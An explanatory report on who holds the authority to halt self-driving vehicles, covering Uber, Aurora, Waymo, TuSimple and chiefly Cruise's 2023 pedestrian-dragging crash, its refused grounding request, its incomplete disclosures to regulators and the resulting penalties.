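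In August 2020 Uber updated its voluntary safety assessment. Bloomberg News reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that the company described new safety management procedures and promised to publish a framework for its safety case so others could review it. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, replied that a consumer-focused agency would have required such reports long before.

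Aurora took over Uber's self-driving division in January 2021, roughly three years before Uber had expected to complete its safety management system. Beuse moved with the division and became Aurora's head of safety. Many of the people and ideas may have survived the move. But Uber's new safety department lasted only about two years, and there is no public example of an employee using concern reporting to ask for a halt. It is therefore hard to judge how the arrangement would have worked under pressure.

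### The title of chief safety officer

Other companies had already begun appointing senior safety executives. Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon later bought, hired Mark Rosekind, a former head of NHTSA, as its chief safety innovation officer in 2017. Deborah Hersman, a former chair of the NTSB, became Waymo's first chief safety officer in January 2019. Beuse had worked at NHTSA for nearly 20 years. He testified to a congressional committee as Aurora's vice president of safety (*The Road Ahead for Automated Vehicles*) and became the company's first chief safety officer in April 2023.

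All three had come from the federal agencies that investigate or regulate vehicle safety. People with that background know how accidents happen in large organisations, and they risk their reputations by endorsing a dangerous programme. They can resign in public, which puts pressure on the company even if they have no formal veto. A company may also value them for reasons that have little to do with stopping vehicles, such as their standing with regulators.

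Published statements about the role described its rank more clearly than its powers. Aurora announced that its chief safety officer would report directly to Chris Urmson, the chief executive, and linked the appointment to completing its safety case for driverless trucks. Urmson, who was also responsible for delivering a commercial launch, was therefore the obvious person to settle any disagreement.

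Beuse's role in the safety case could matter more than his title. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes separate safety cases for different uses. The case for trucks with a person on board relied on claims about how Aurora hired, trained and supervised its vehicle operators. Those claims would no longer hold once the person left the cab, so the company needed a different case before it could run trucks with no one on board. Beuse held release approval if he could delay the launch by declaring that case incomplete, but he was an adviser if he led the work and Urmson decided whether it was good enough.

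Beuse told Tech Brew that his work included writing safety policies, measuring how well they worked, surveying employees and reviewing their concerns. None of these tasks requires the power to stop a launch, so his account does not establish whether he had it.

Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework* (October 2020) described a more collective arrangement. It mentioned "governance structures" that helped the company monitor and review safety-related decisions, though reviewing a decision is a weaker power than blocking it. It also mentioned a field safety programme that gathered concerns from employees, riders and the public. A committee can bring together people who understand different parts of the system and is harder to pressure than one person, but each member may assume that somebody else will object.

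### What the engineering standards require

Two technical standards come closer than job titles to specifying who must check a vehicle's safety. Both are voluntary in the United States unless a law or contract requires them.

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, meaning protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. A company that follows it rates each hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The ratings for hazards that need special safety measures run from A to D, with D the most demanding. For products with D-rated hazards, the person who assesses whether the company has achieved functional safety must be independent of the department that made the product in management, resources and the authority to release it.

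Under ISO 26262, the assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The release documents must carry the name and signature of the person responsible for releasing the product. Had Uber followed this procedure for its test cars, the documents would have given investigators that person's name. The standard keeps the assessor separate from those with release authority, so the assessor gives an opinion and someone else signs. A company could give the assessor a veto by making its own rule that nobody may sign after a rejection, but ISO 26262 does not require this.

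The standard also covers less than its name suggests, because weaknesses of design fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448. In the Tempe crash, much of the software worked as Uber had designed it, but the design did not allow for jaywalkers. Aurora uses both standards, and gave ice as an example of a limit it already knew about. Its system was not designed for icy roads, so the company did not deploy it on them. Someone has to decide whether to ground the vehicles whenever the temperature drops, and engineering analysis cannot determine who should have that authority.

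UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards body UL, specifically covers self-driving vehicles. Koopman led the drafting. It requires a company to build a safety case and have someone independent assess it. The assessor may be an employee if they are sufficiently independent of the people who built the case. An assessor who finds a serious gap can refuse to confirm that the company meets the standard. The company then can't claim to conform with UL 4600, but the standard has no provision for taking its cars off the road.

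Neither standard gives a safety officer the authority to halt operation of vehicles already in use. They mainly make a problem harder to ignore, because an independent assessor has to write the objection down, and a later investigator or lawyer could find it. How much this protects anyone depends on whether the company hires a demanding assessor. Aurora wrote in its 2025 report that it had internally assessed its conformance with a number of voluntary standards.

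### TuSimple's crash and the lawsuit

TuSimple, a San Diego company, was also developing self-driving trucks. In April 2022 one crashed on an Arizona freeway during testing. *Mullen to step down from TuSimple amid securities lawsuit* (Land Line, 2022) describes a video in which the test driver reaches over to switch on the autonomous functions and the truck immediately jerks left and hits the median, nearly striking other vehicles.

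TuSimple attributed the crash to human error. According to Hard Working Trucks, the Wall Street Journal reported on August 1 that the automated system had turned the wheel and that blaming the accident entirely on a person was misleading. The driver may well have made a mistake, but a safety officer who saw the video would still have wanted to know why the system could steer a truck sharply across a freeway as soon as someone switched it on, and whether the other trucks would do the same.

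TuSimple's share price fell 9.7% on the day of the article. On August 31 an investor, Austin Dicker, sued on behalf of people who had bought shares since the company went public in April 2021. He alleged that TuSimple had overstated its commitment to safety, concealed significant problems with its technology and rushed its testing to beat competitors, and that its culture ignored safety in favour of ambitious schedules. Bloomberg Law, in *TuSimple Legal Chief Leaves Truck Startup After Investor Lawsuit* (2022), summarised part of the case as an accusation that the company had suppressed safety concerns before it went public.

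James Mullen, TuSimple's chief legal and administrative officer, was one of the defendants. He had been acting head of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies. He gave notice of his resignation on the day Dicker sued. He wrote publicly that he was excited about the next stage of his career, and the news reports do not connect his departure to any internal safety dispute.

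Mullen's background would have made him seem a natural person to hear safety concerns, but his role as the company's chief lawyer made him an awkward choice. A chief lawyer has to protect the company from liability, and a written warning about a dangerous truck creates liability as soon as it exists. The lawyer may still give excellent advice about the warning, but an employee who wants the truck off the road would do better to send it to someone whose main duty is to reduce the risk and who does not also have to prepare the company's defence.

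In 2024 TuSimple agreed to pay $189 million to settle the case brought by shareholders who said they had lost money on its stock. The company paid $174 million and its insurers paid the rest, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple plans to settle federal fraud lawsuit for $189M*. All the defendants denied wrongdoing. By then the case also included claims that TuSimple had failed to disclose its insiders' control of Hydron, a Chinese competitor, so the size of the payment is a poor guide to the strength of the safety allegations. No court decided whether managers had suppressed anyone's concerns, and the settlement did not establish who at TuSimple could have grounded the trucks.

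TuSimple had a national security agreement with the federal committee that reviews foreign investment. In 2022 there were temporary vacancies in the job of security director and on the board's government security committee. The federal committee pursued these vacancies, along with questions about technology transfers, and TuSimple settled in May 2024 without admitting fault. The federal government was therefore willing to require a self-driving company to fill a particular post when it was worried about technology going to China, but it had no equivalent requirement for a person responsible for preventing crashes.

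### Warnings at Cruise

In May 2022, the CPUC was considering whether to let Cruise charge passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco. Someone who claimed to be a Cruise employee wrote to the regulator anonymously, warning that the company regularly lost contact with its cars, which could leave them stranded and blocking the street. The letter also claimed that employees generally did not think Cruise was ready to launch but were afraid to admit it because of what its leaders and investors expected.

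Cruise defended its safety record and pointed out that government agencies tracked it. The commission approved the permit in June.

An anonymous letter is weak evidence on its own. The commission could not easily question the writer or find out how much of the operation they had seen, and a claim about what employees generally believed would have been hard to verify. But the commission could have checked the allegation about stranded cars against Cruise's own records. If the writer was right about the fear inside the company, even a well-designed system for reporting concerns to management would not have helped much.

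Cruise's own staff also documented hazards before the San Francisco dragging. In November 2023, a month after the crash, The Intercept reported on earlier internal safety assessments and chat messages. According to these materials, the cars had trouble recognising children in some situations and might not take extra care around them. The cars also struggled to detect large holes in the road, including construction excavations where people might be working. In one assessment, staff concluded that Cruise could not rule out a driverless car hitting a child. In a test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy and still struck it with a mirror.

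These warnings were more specific than the anonymous letter, and they came from Cruise's own process for finding risks. The company evidently employed people who looked for hazards and recorded them, but it is not publicly known whether any of them could have kept the driverless cars off the road until engineers fixed the problems. Cruise kept its driverless service running until late October 2023.

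Cruise told The Intercept that it had the lowest tolerance for any risk of contact with children, and that its driverless cars had always performed better than a human benchmark. It added, correctly, that no vehicle could have zero risk of collision. But a comparison with human drivers across all kinds of driving does not address a warning about children, because a fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still be worse at noticing a small child.

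## Cruise in October 2023 and the refused request to ground the fleet

On October 3, 2023, the day after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it. The teams' concern had reached the two people who could act on it, whereas nobody can be sure who at Uber read Robbie Miller's email before the Tempe crash.

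Most of the evidence about that answer comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired three weeks later to examine its dealings with regulators. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report and filed it with the CPUC, along with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel's review excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and the company's safety processes, so the report covers the grounding decision in one paragraph out of more than 100 pages.

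### The crash

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Market Street, in the right-hand lane, next to a human-driven Nissan. The light turned green, and a pedestrian started across the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. According to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path.

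The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. Cruise's software had been tracking her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it planned the Cruise car's route without accounting for that possibility. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. By then the software could no longer track her reliably. It braked for an unidentified object in the car's path, which it treated as a possible person, but so late that the car slowed by only 0.5 mph and hit her at 18.6 mph. The left front wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

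Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. It also calculated that the car would have stopped in time if it had started braking when she landed in its lane. That makes it hard to see why Exponent thought a collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, two seconds before she landed there.

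The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise had programmed it to make an emergency stop after the most serious collisions and to pull over after less serious ones, including some side impacts. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the software used to locate a collision could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, recorded a side collision and began to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a labelling error in its map prevented the software from recognising that it could stop there.

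The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made the wheels turn at different speeds, and the car stopped only because its software treated the difference as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its side cameras had her lower legs in view the whole time. Exponent judged this part of the crash much more harshly, concluding that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

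She survived with severe injuries.

### How the news reached the chief executive

Remote assistants in Arizona, who worked for a contractor, were the first people to see the crash. They received video and sound from the car within seconds. One later recalled, "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see and hear the bumps". Another remembered that the car was already pulling over. A Cruise employee recorded these recollections in notes on October 10 and 12, and Quinn Emanuel found no indication that anyone at Cruise had spoken to the remote assistants about the crash before then. The firm could not interview either assistant.

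According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, firefighters were using heavy rescue tools to free the woman at 9:40 p.m. Nine minutes later, Cruise's incident response team classed the crash as Sev-1, the grade for minor collisions. The team did not raise the crash to Sev-0, the most serious grade, which covers moderate to major injuries and deaths, until 11:31 p.m. Koopman found no explanation for the original grade, since the remote assistants and the contractors at the scene knew that the car had seriously injured someone.

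The upgrade paged up to 200 more employees, and Vogt joined an online "War Room" shortly before midnight. The War Room was meant to establish what had happened and decide what to do next, but executives concentrated almost entirely on correcting early news reports, which had left out the Nissan and blamed Cruise for the first impact. Vogt reportedly told colleagues that nothing would go to the media without his approval.

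Meanwhile, Cruise already had evidence of the dragging. A contractor at the scene had seen blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and had taken more than 100 photographs and videos. Someone told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the images in the usual chat channel. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The images reached the company's incident database at 2:23 a.m. The car's full 45-second video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until it had finished processing all the car's other data, more than four hours later.

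Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out what had happened from other data. At 3:45 a.m. he told the War Room channel, which then had 77 employees, that the car had stopped and then driven on another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved. "I believe so," Wood replied.

More than 100 people, including West, attended a crisis management meeting at 6:00 a.m. Seventeen minutes in, an engineer who had joined late messaged Wood to ask whether anyone had mentioned the car's second movement. Wood answered that nobody had and that he would. At 6:25 West passed the news to Vogt and five other senior leaders. According to Luu, Vogt responded by suggesting a simulation of how a Cruise car would have behaved in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful".

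At 6:45 the senior leaders discussed whether to correct the company's public statement, which did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and decided not to. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's communications staff were still telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her.

Vogt had learned of the dragging about nine hours after it happened. He might have learned even later if Wood had not searched the remote assistance data in the middle of the night.

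### The 12:40 meeting

The safety and engineering teams met twice that morning to analyse why the car had moved. They presented their findings to the crisis team at 12:05 p.m. and to the senior leaders at 12:40, with a chart of the car's movements. Vogt reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet rather than continuing to look for a place to pull over.

The teams then asked whether to ground the fleet until engineers could produce a "hot fix", a quick, targeted change to help the cars better detect pedestrians, including any underneath them. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall driving and safety records. Vogt reportedly called the crash extremely rare and an "edge case", an engineering term for a situation at the limits of what a system can handle.

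Quinn Emanuel does not name the people who raised the question or describe how hard they pressed it. Asking whether to ground a fleet is milder than recommending that it be grounded, and some of those present may have agreed with the answer. The firm also mentions no written risk assessment and no date for reconsidering the decision.

It also doesn't mention any discussion of a compromise. Cruise could have put safety drivers back in the cars, or programmed the cars to stay where they were after any collision until a remote assistant had looked at the scene. It eventually chose a remedy similar to the second option. When Cruise recalled 950 driving systems in early November, it said the new software would have kept the car stationary on October 2.

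Vogt and West closed the War Room that day, and the crisis team held its last meeting about the crash at 6:05 p.m. Some employees suggested a smaller group keep meeting. The chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, liked the idea, but it never happened.

Cruise's driverless cars kept running in San Francisco for three more weeks, until the DMV suspended the company's permits on October 24. Days later, Cruise paused driverless service everywhere else. It told NHTSA that the pause was "not related to any new on-road incidents" and that it wanted to rebuild public trust. Cruise could therefore halt the whole driverless fleet without waiting for another crash. The main change since October 3 was in the company's standing with regulators and the public.

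### What a good record shows about a new failure

Cruise had a reasonable case for keeping its fleet on the road. It counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and a human driver had set off the crash. A company that grounded its fleet after every unusual collision might never run a reliable service. If Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers, a shutdown would also have put some passengers into more dangerous cars.

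A later estimate from Cruise gives Vogt some support. *Important Updates from Cruise*, the company's recall announcement, put the risk of a similar collision that could seriously injure someone at one every 10 million to 100 million miles before the software change. If the fleet had driven 500,000 miles between October 3 and October 24, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of a repeat would have been between 0.5% and 5%. The lower figure might be tolerable, but a 5% chance of another such collision seems a lot to accept for three weeks of taxi rides.

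As far as the published account shows, Vogt did not cite any such estimate at the 12:40 meeting, and Cruise had driven too few miles to produce one. A standard 95% confidence interval for one event in five million miles runs from about one every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million, so the event could have been far more common or far rarer than Vogt believed. Koopman (2024) points out in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that road deaths are commonly counted per 100 million miles, about 20 times the distance Cruise had driven.

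But the bigger problem is that the relevant evidence was how the cars behaved after running someone over, not their overall record. In nearly all of those five million miles, the car did not hit anybody. Those miles help to estimate how often a Cruise car will end up on top of a person, but they are almost no help in predicting what it will do next. Cruise had one known case, in which the car drove off with the woman underneath.

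There was also good reason to expect other cars to do the same. That morning Wood had prepared an explanation for NHTSA, saying that Cruise's remote assistance had characterised the crash as a minor collision, for which pulling over was the "design response". If pulling over was part of the design, the same misjudgement could make any car running the same software do it.

Koopman argues that a rare event can still be an unacceptable risk if the harm is severe, and that companies should automatically hold some kind of safety stand-down, a pause to look for causes, after a high-profile accident. In his view, Cruise lost a chance to focus its staff on finding technical and process failures by not pausing. Some automatic pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, but on October 3 Cruise already knew that its car had dragged someone and did not yet have a fix. Vogt and West had a fair argument against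 a long shutdown, but a poor one against stopping for a few days, or at least disabling the feature that made cars pull over after collisions.

### Who could have overruled them

The Quinn Emanuel report does not name Cruise's head of safety. After the crash, Cruise made Louise Zhang, its vice president of safety and systems, interim chief safety officer while it looked for a permanent one, who would report directly to the chief executive. Her existing title suggests she was already the most senior safety officer in October, but neither Cruise's announcement nor the report establishes that, or whom she reported to at the time. The report also does not place her at the 12:40 meeting.

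The report also does not set out any rule about who could ground the fleet. Cruise had a "Safety Escalation Team", and one of its members went to the scene, but the report does not explain what the team could do about a concern. Cruise also had a written playbook for Sev-0 incidents, with roles for an incident commander, the crisis team and the senior leaders. At least one interviewee said staff had abandoned it that night as "too manually intensive". The report's summary of the playbook covers stabilising the scene, assessing the problem and planning the recovery, but does not mention stopping other cars.

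Quinn Emanuel was not asked to review safety processes, so a rule about who could stop the fleet may have existed without appearing in its report. Events on October 3 suggest that safety staff had no authority to stop it themselves. They had evidence of a dangerous fault and thought grounding the fleet was worth discussing, but they took the question to two executives while the cars kept driving. The executives refused, and apparently no one took the matter further.

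In theory, a safety officer with a right to address Cruise's board could have taken the disagreement straight to the company's majority owner, General Motors. GM owned about 79% of Cruise, and according to WardsAuto, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board in November 2023. GM had also told investors that as Cruise expanded, safety would "continue to be the gating metric". Quinn Emanuel does not record anyone raising the disagreement with GM on October 3, or any rule that allowed or forbade it. The firm found that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM".

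GM changed Cruise's mind once it got involved. Around the start of November, it pressed Cruise to mention the dragging in a written report to NHTSA. One of Cruise's managing lawyers thought this unnecessary because the forthcoming recall notice would cover it, but Bleich had the report changed. This does not prove that GM would have grounded the cars a month earlier, since GM, too, wanted Cruise to expand, and correcting a document costs far less than stopping a taxi service.

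### What Cruise told the agencies

While the safety and engineering teams were analysing the car's movement, a separate group of lawyers and government affairs staff was briefing officials about the crash. Wood, an engineer working from home with a poor internet connection, was the only person who attended all four main briefings on October 3.

| Audience | Time | The video | Discussion of the dragging |
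|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | 10:05 a.m. | Connection problems | None |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m. | Froze or blacked out; Wood also paused it after the impact to take questions and did not restart it | None |
| DMV and highway patrol | 11:30 a.m. | Connection problems; the two sides later disagreed about which video Cruise had played | None |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m. | Played several times without trouble | Yes, because the officials noticed the movement and asked |

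Cruise planned to play the 45-second video and wait for questions, believing the video would "speak for itself". But NHTSA had already emailed questions before its briefing, asking how the car had behaved after the impact and whether the software or a remote assistant could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. At Cruise's preparatory meeting, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Yet under the draft talking points, she would tell NHTSA that Cruise had found no fault in the car's response.

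During the NHTSA briefing, somebody remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether Wood or an official said it first, and the remark was probably about how rescuers had freed the woman. Nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved with her underneath. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

Bleich and David Estrada, the head of government affairs, sat with the DMV's director for the 11:30 briefing. Bleich told investigators that he did not yet know about the dragging. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video, but a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive and the firm had not heard the DMV's side. Several employees also reported hearing that a colleague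 was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging and, in one account, had said "we dodged a bullet".

The firm did not find enough evidence to establish that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It pointed out that the company gave NHTSA the full video the same day and answered city officials' questions about the dragging. These disclosures are good evidence against a coordinated plan to hide the dragging, but weaker evidence that everyone involved wanted the agencies to know, since a person can leave a fact out and hope that nobody asks.

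The 12:05 and 12:40 meetings gave Cruise a chance to correct the omission. A senior regulatory lawyer and the vice president of global government affairs were among those who heard the engineers' findings, but no one called NHTSA or the DMV to explain them. Cruise's first written crash report to NHTSA, filed at 2:37 p.m., about two hours after the request to ground the fleet, did not mention the dragging.

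A paralegal drafted Cruise's crash report to NHTSA, and company policy required Fenrick and the communications director to approve it. During the review, the wording changed from "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her. NHTSA's instructions call for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but nobody discussed adding that the car had dragged her. Fenrick knew about the dragging, but the paralegal told investigators that he did not.

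The ten-day report had even less oversight. Cruise let the paralegal decide whether there was anything new to add, and he needed approval only if he decided that there was, so nobody would check whether he had missed something. He asked colleagues in a chat message whether there were any updates on the incident, and on the pedestrian in particular. An employee who dealt with the police replied, "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, found nothing new in the incident database and filed a report stating that there were no updates. Forbes had already published an article about the dragging on October 6. Quinn Emanuel's main text dates the filing to October 10, while its timeline, according to Luu, gives October 11.

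As Quinn Emanuel describes it, Cruise's approval process gave a say to the communications director but not to a safety officer. The law firm recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve every accident report, together with a regulatory lawyer. Somebody from the teams that presented at 12:40 would probably have caught the omission. But this release approval would cover only paperwork, and the law firm did not recommend who should be able to ground the cars.

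It otherwise criticised Cruise's leaders severely, blaming poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and stating that during the crisis "there was no captain of the ship". It passed no judgement on the refusal to ground the fleet. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Vogt resigned in November, and Lynch (2023) named West, Bleich and Estrada among those who left in December.

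### The engineering questions

Koopman used the two reports to study the safety engineering that Quinn Emanuel had left out. He warned readers to assume that a law firm paid by Cruise would present the facts as favourably to the company as it could, but he thought the basic facts were accurate enough to learn from.

Koopman's criticism starts several seconds before the impact, when the car sped up while a pedestrian was in the crosswalk ahead. California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down in that situation, and a slower car would have had more time to react. Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" in their first analysis, but Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car will hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. Even without predicting where she would land, the software could have slowed the car because something dangerous was happening a few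 feet away.

He also objects that the software stopped accounting for her once it lost track of her. It had tracked her for more than half a minute, but it had no way to allow for the likelihood that she was still nearby. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and much of the danger, as in Tempe, came from what the designers had not provided for.

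Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a person's permission before making the move that dragged the pedestrian. A remote assistant was connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had set off again after a twentieth of a second at rest. Cruise described the pullover as a way of reaching a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. Pulling over may reduce risk when a car has a flat tyre, but it is dangerous if somebody is underneath. Koopman suspects, though the reports do not confirm it, that Cruise chose to move its cars quickly because the city had often complained about stranded robotaxis blocking the road.

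Koopman thinks a safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging and could also have called for help. Neither Cruise nor its contractors appear to have contacted the emergency services; a bystander did, about two minutes after the crash. Koopman concludes that Cruise took the drivers out of its cars too early. A person in the driver's seat may not be watching the road, as in the Tempe crash, but even a distracted driver would probably feel it run over something and stop the car.

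Long before October 2, someone at Cruise had decided that a car could move by itself after a side impact. A safety officer who had to approve the feature's release could have asked what would happen if the software mistook the front of the car for the side. Koopman could not tell from the reports whether Cruise had identified this risk and accepted it, or had never listed it. An officer with a veto might have prevented the dragging if Cruise had knowingly accepted the risk. If nobody had thought of it, the officer would have had no reason to veto the feature before the morning of October 3, and by then would have needed the authority to ground the fleet.

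## How regulators judged Cruise, 2023 to 2024

On October 24, 2023, California's DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads, three weeks after Kyle Vogt and Gil West declined to do so. Over the next 13 months, the CPUC, NHTSA and federal prosecutors all penalised the company. Their published documents describe what each thought Cruise had done wrong.

### The DMV's suspension

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and driverless testing. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023), which covers the commercial permit, gives two legal grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

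The DMV based its first ground on the pullover. It found that moving the car with a pedestrian underneath had increased the risk of further injury, and that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely in such incidents. Philip Koopman's criticism begins with how the car approached the crosswalk, which the DMV did not criticise.

The second ground was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at the October 3 briefing. The department said it had learned of the dragging only from another agency. It received the full video on October 13.

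The suspension had no end date and carried no fine. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. It could request a hearing, but its driverless cars had to stay off the road in the meantime. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so it could still test on public roads with someone in the car who could stop it.

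The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted. It met Cruise again during that time and may have been checking the company's account, but any of the driverless cars could have repeated the pullover in the meantime.

### The recall

In early November, Cruise recalled the driving systems in all 950 of its cars to change how they responded after a collision, Newsday reported. A recall is not a punishment, and this one took no cars off the road because Cruise had already parked its driverless fleet.

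About five weeks passed between the crash and the recall. Cruise might have finished the software fix sooner if it had been unable to earn fares until the fix was done.

NHTSA had also opened a defect investigation in October. It was still open in September 2024, when the agency settled a separate complaint about Cruise's crash reports.

### Fifteen days at the CPUC

The DMV's action automatically suspended Cruise's permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers in driverless cars. The CPUC could still have revoked that permit, but it focused on what Cruise had told CPUC staff.

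On December 1, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) describes a phone call on October 3 in which a Cruise employee told a commission analyst that the car had stopped immediately on impact, but did not mention that it had dragged the pedestrian. The commission requested video two days later and received the full version on October 19. It counted 15 days, from October 3 to October 18, in which Cruise had withheld a full account. Cruise employees, however, told the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise published, that the commission had declined an offer to see the full video.

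The commission also objected to an October 24 blog post in which Cruise claimed it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video.

Cruise allegedly broke a permit condition on sharing crash reports and a rule against misleading the commission. A company can break that rule without intending to, by leaving out an essential fact, so the commission did not have to decide whether anyone at Cruise had meant to deceive it.

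Under one of the laws cited in the ruling, any officer, director, agent or employee of a passenger carrier who violates the commission's requirements commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, three months in jail, or both. The commission ordered only the company to appear.

In January 2024 Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and supply more crash data, and proposed a form of mediation. Local News Matters reported that the judge, Robert Mason, refused because Cruise, as the only party, would be negotiating with itself. At a hearing on February 6, Mason compared the company to Eddie Haskell, a television character who misled people by telling half the truth with a wide smile. He asked why Cruise should pay less than $112,500, and its president, Craig Glidden, immediately offered that amount.

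The new figure was $7,500 for each of the 15 days, which Claims Journal (2024) reported as the maximum penalty allowed. The December ruling had also cited a general law allowing up to $100,000 per offence, which could have totalled $1.5 million over 15 days. But that law applies only where no other penalty exists, so the smaller maximum may have been the right one.

San Francisco's transport agency opposed the deal. It argued in *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) that the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports were inaccurate and incomplete, and that the commission should form its own view of the crash. The city also wanted standards for giving the commission complete video and audio.

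The commission's presiding officer accepted the modified settlement on June 20, 2024 (CPUC, 2024). The commission declined to conduct the independent investigation the city wanted, SFist (2024) reported. Quinn Emanuel had not examined Cruise's safety processes, so an outside investigation might have established who had the authority to ground the fleet. The settlement replaced a hearing that would have put Cruise's representatives under oath, though the questions on its agenda all concerned disclosure.

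### NHTSA's consent order

A consent order is a binding order that an agency issues with a company's agreement to settle a dispute out of court. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, dealt with the crash reports that Cruise filed on October 3 and October 11, 2023. NHTSA asserted that Cruise left the dragging out of both reports even though it knew about it when it filed them. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on November 3.

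Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all for low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Those gaps were far less serious than the omission in October.

Cruise had to meet with NHTSA every 90 days for two years, and the agency could add a third year. Cruise had to report where its cars operated, what it had changed in their software and which traffic laws the cars were known to have broken. It also had to report the safety benchmarks it needed to meet before maintaining or expanding its service, and any that would require it to reduce service.

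A written benchmark for cutting back operations could have helped the teams that asked on October 3 whether to ground the fleet. Vogt and West would have had to explain why Cruise should depart from its own rule, instead of weighing one crash against millions of miles. But NHTSA let Cruise decide which results would require a cutback, and did not require it to name the person who would order one.

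Cruise promised that representatives of its owner, General Motors, would attend the quarterly meetings, where they could hear the agency's concerns directly. Cruise also had to submit a plan for improving its crash reporting. It could have used the plan to give a safety officer the authority to approve accident reports, as Quinn Emanuel had recommended, but the consent order did not require this.

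### The federal prosecutors' agreement

In November 2024 Cruise settled a criminal charge through a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but postpone prosecution, and normally drop the charge if the company meets their conditions. The consumer group Public Citizen, which criticises these agreements as lenient, points out that they let defendants avoid pleading guilty.

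Cruise was charged with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The false record was the written report that omitted the dragging. Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and cooperate with government investigations. It also had to set up a "Safety Compliance Program" and report on it every year. If it broke the agreement within three years, prosecutors could revive the case.

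The prosecutors gave several reasons for settling. Cruise had published the results of its internal investigation, shared some privileged documents and made witnesses available for interviews. It had also ensured that the employees it identified as responsible no longer worked there. The prosecutors announced no charges against any individual.

Their announcement does not describe what the Safety Compliance Program had to include or who would run it. The program could have given a safety officer new powers or dealt mainly with accurate reporting, the subject of the charge.

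The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, also opened an inquiry into Cruise. The inquiry has led to no publicly known charge or penalty.

### Did Cruise mislead people knowingly?

In January 2024 the law firm Quinn Emanuel found too little evidence to conclude that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later Cruise admitted to an offence that involves intent to influence an investigation.

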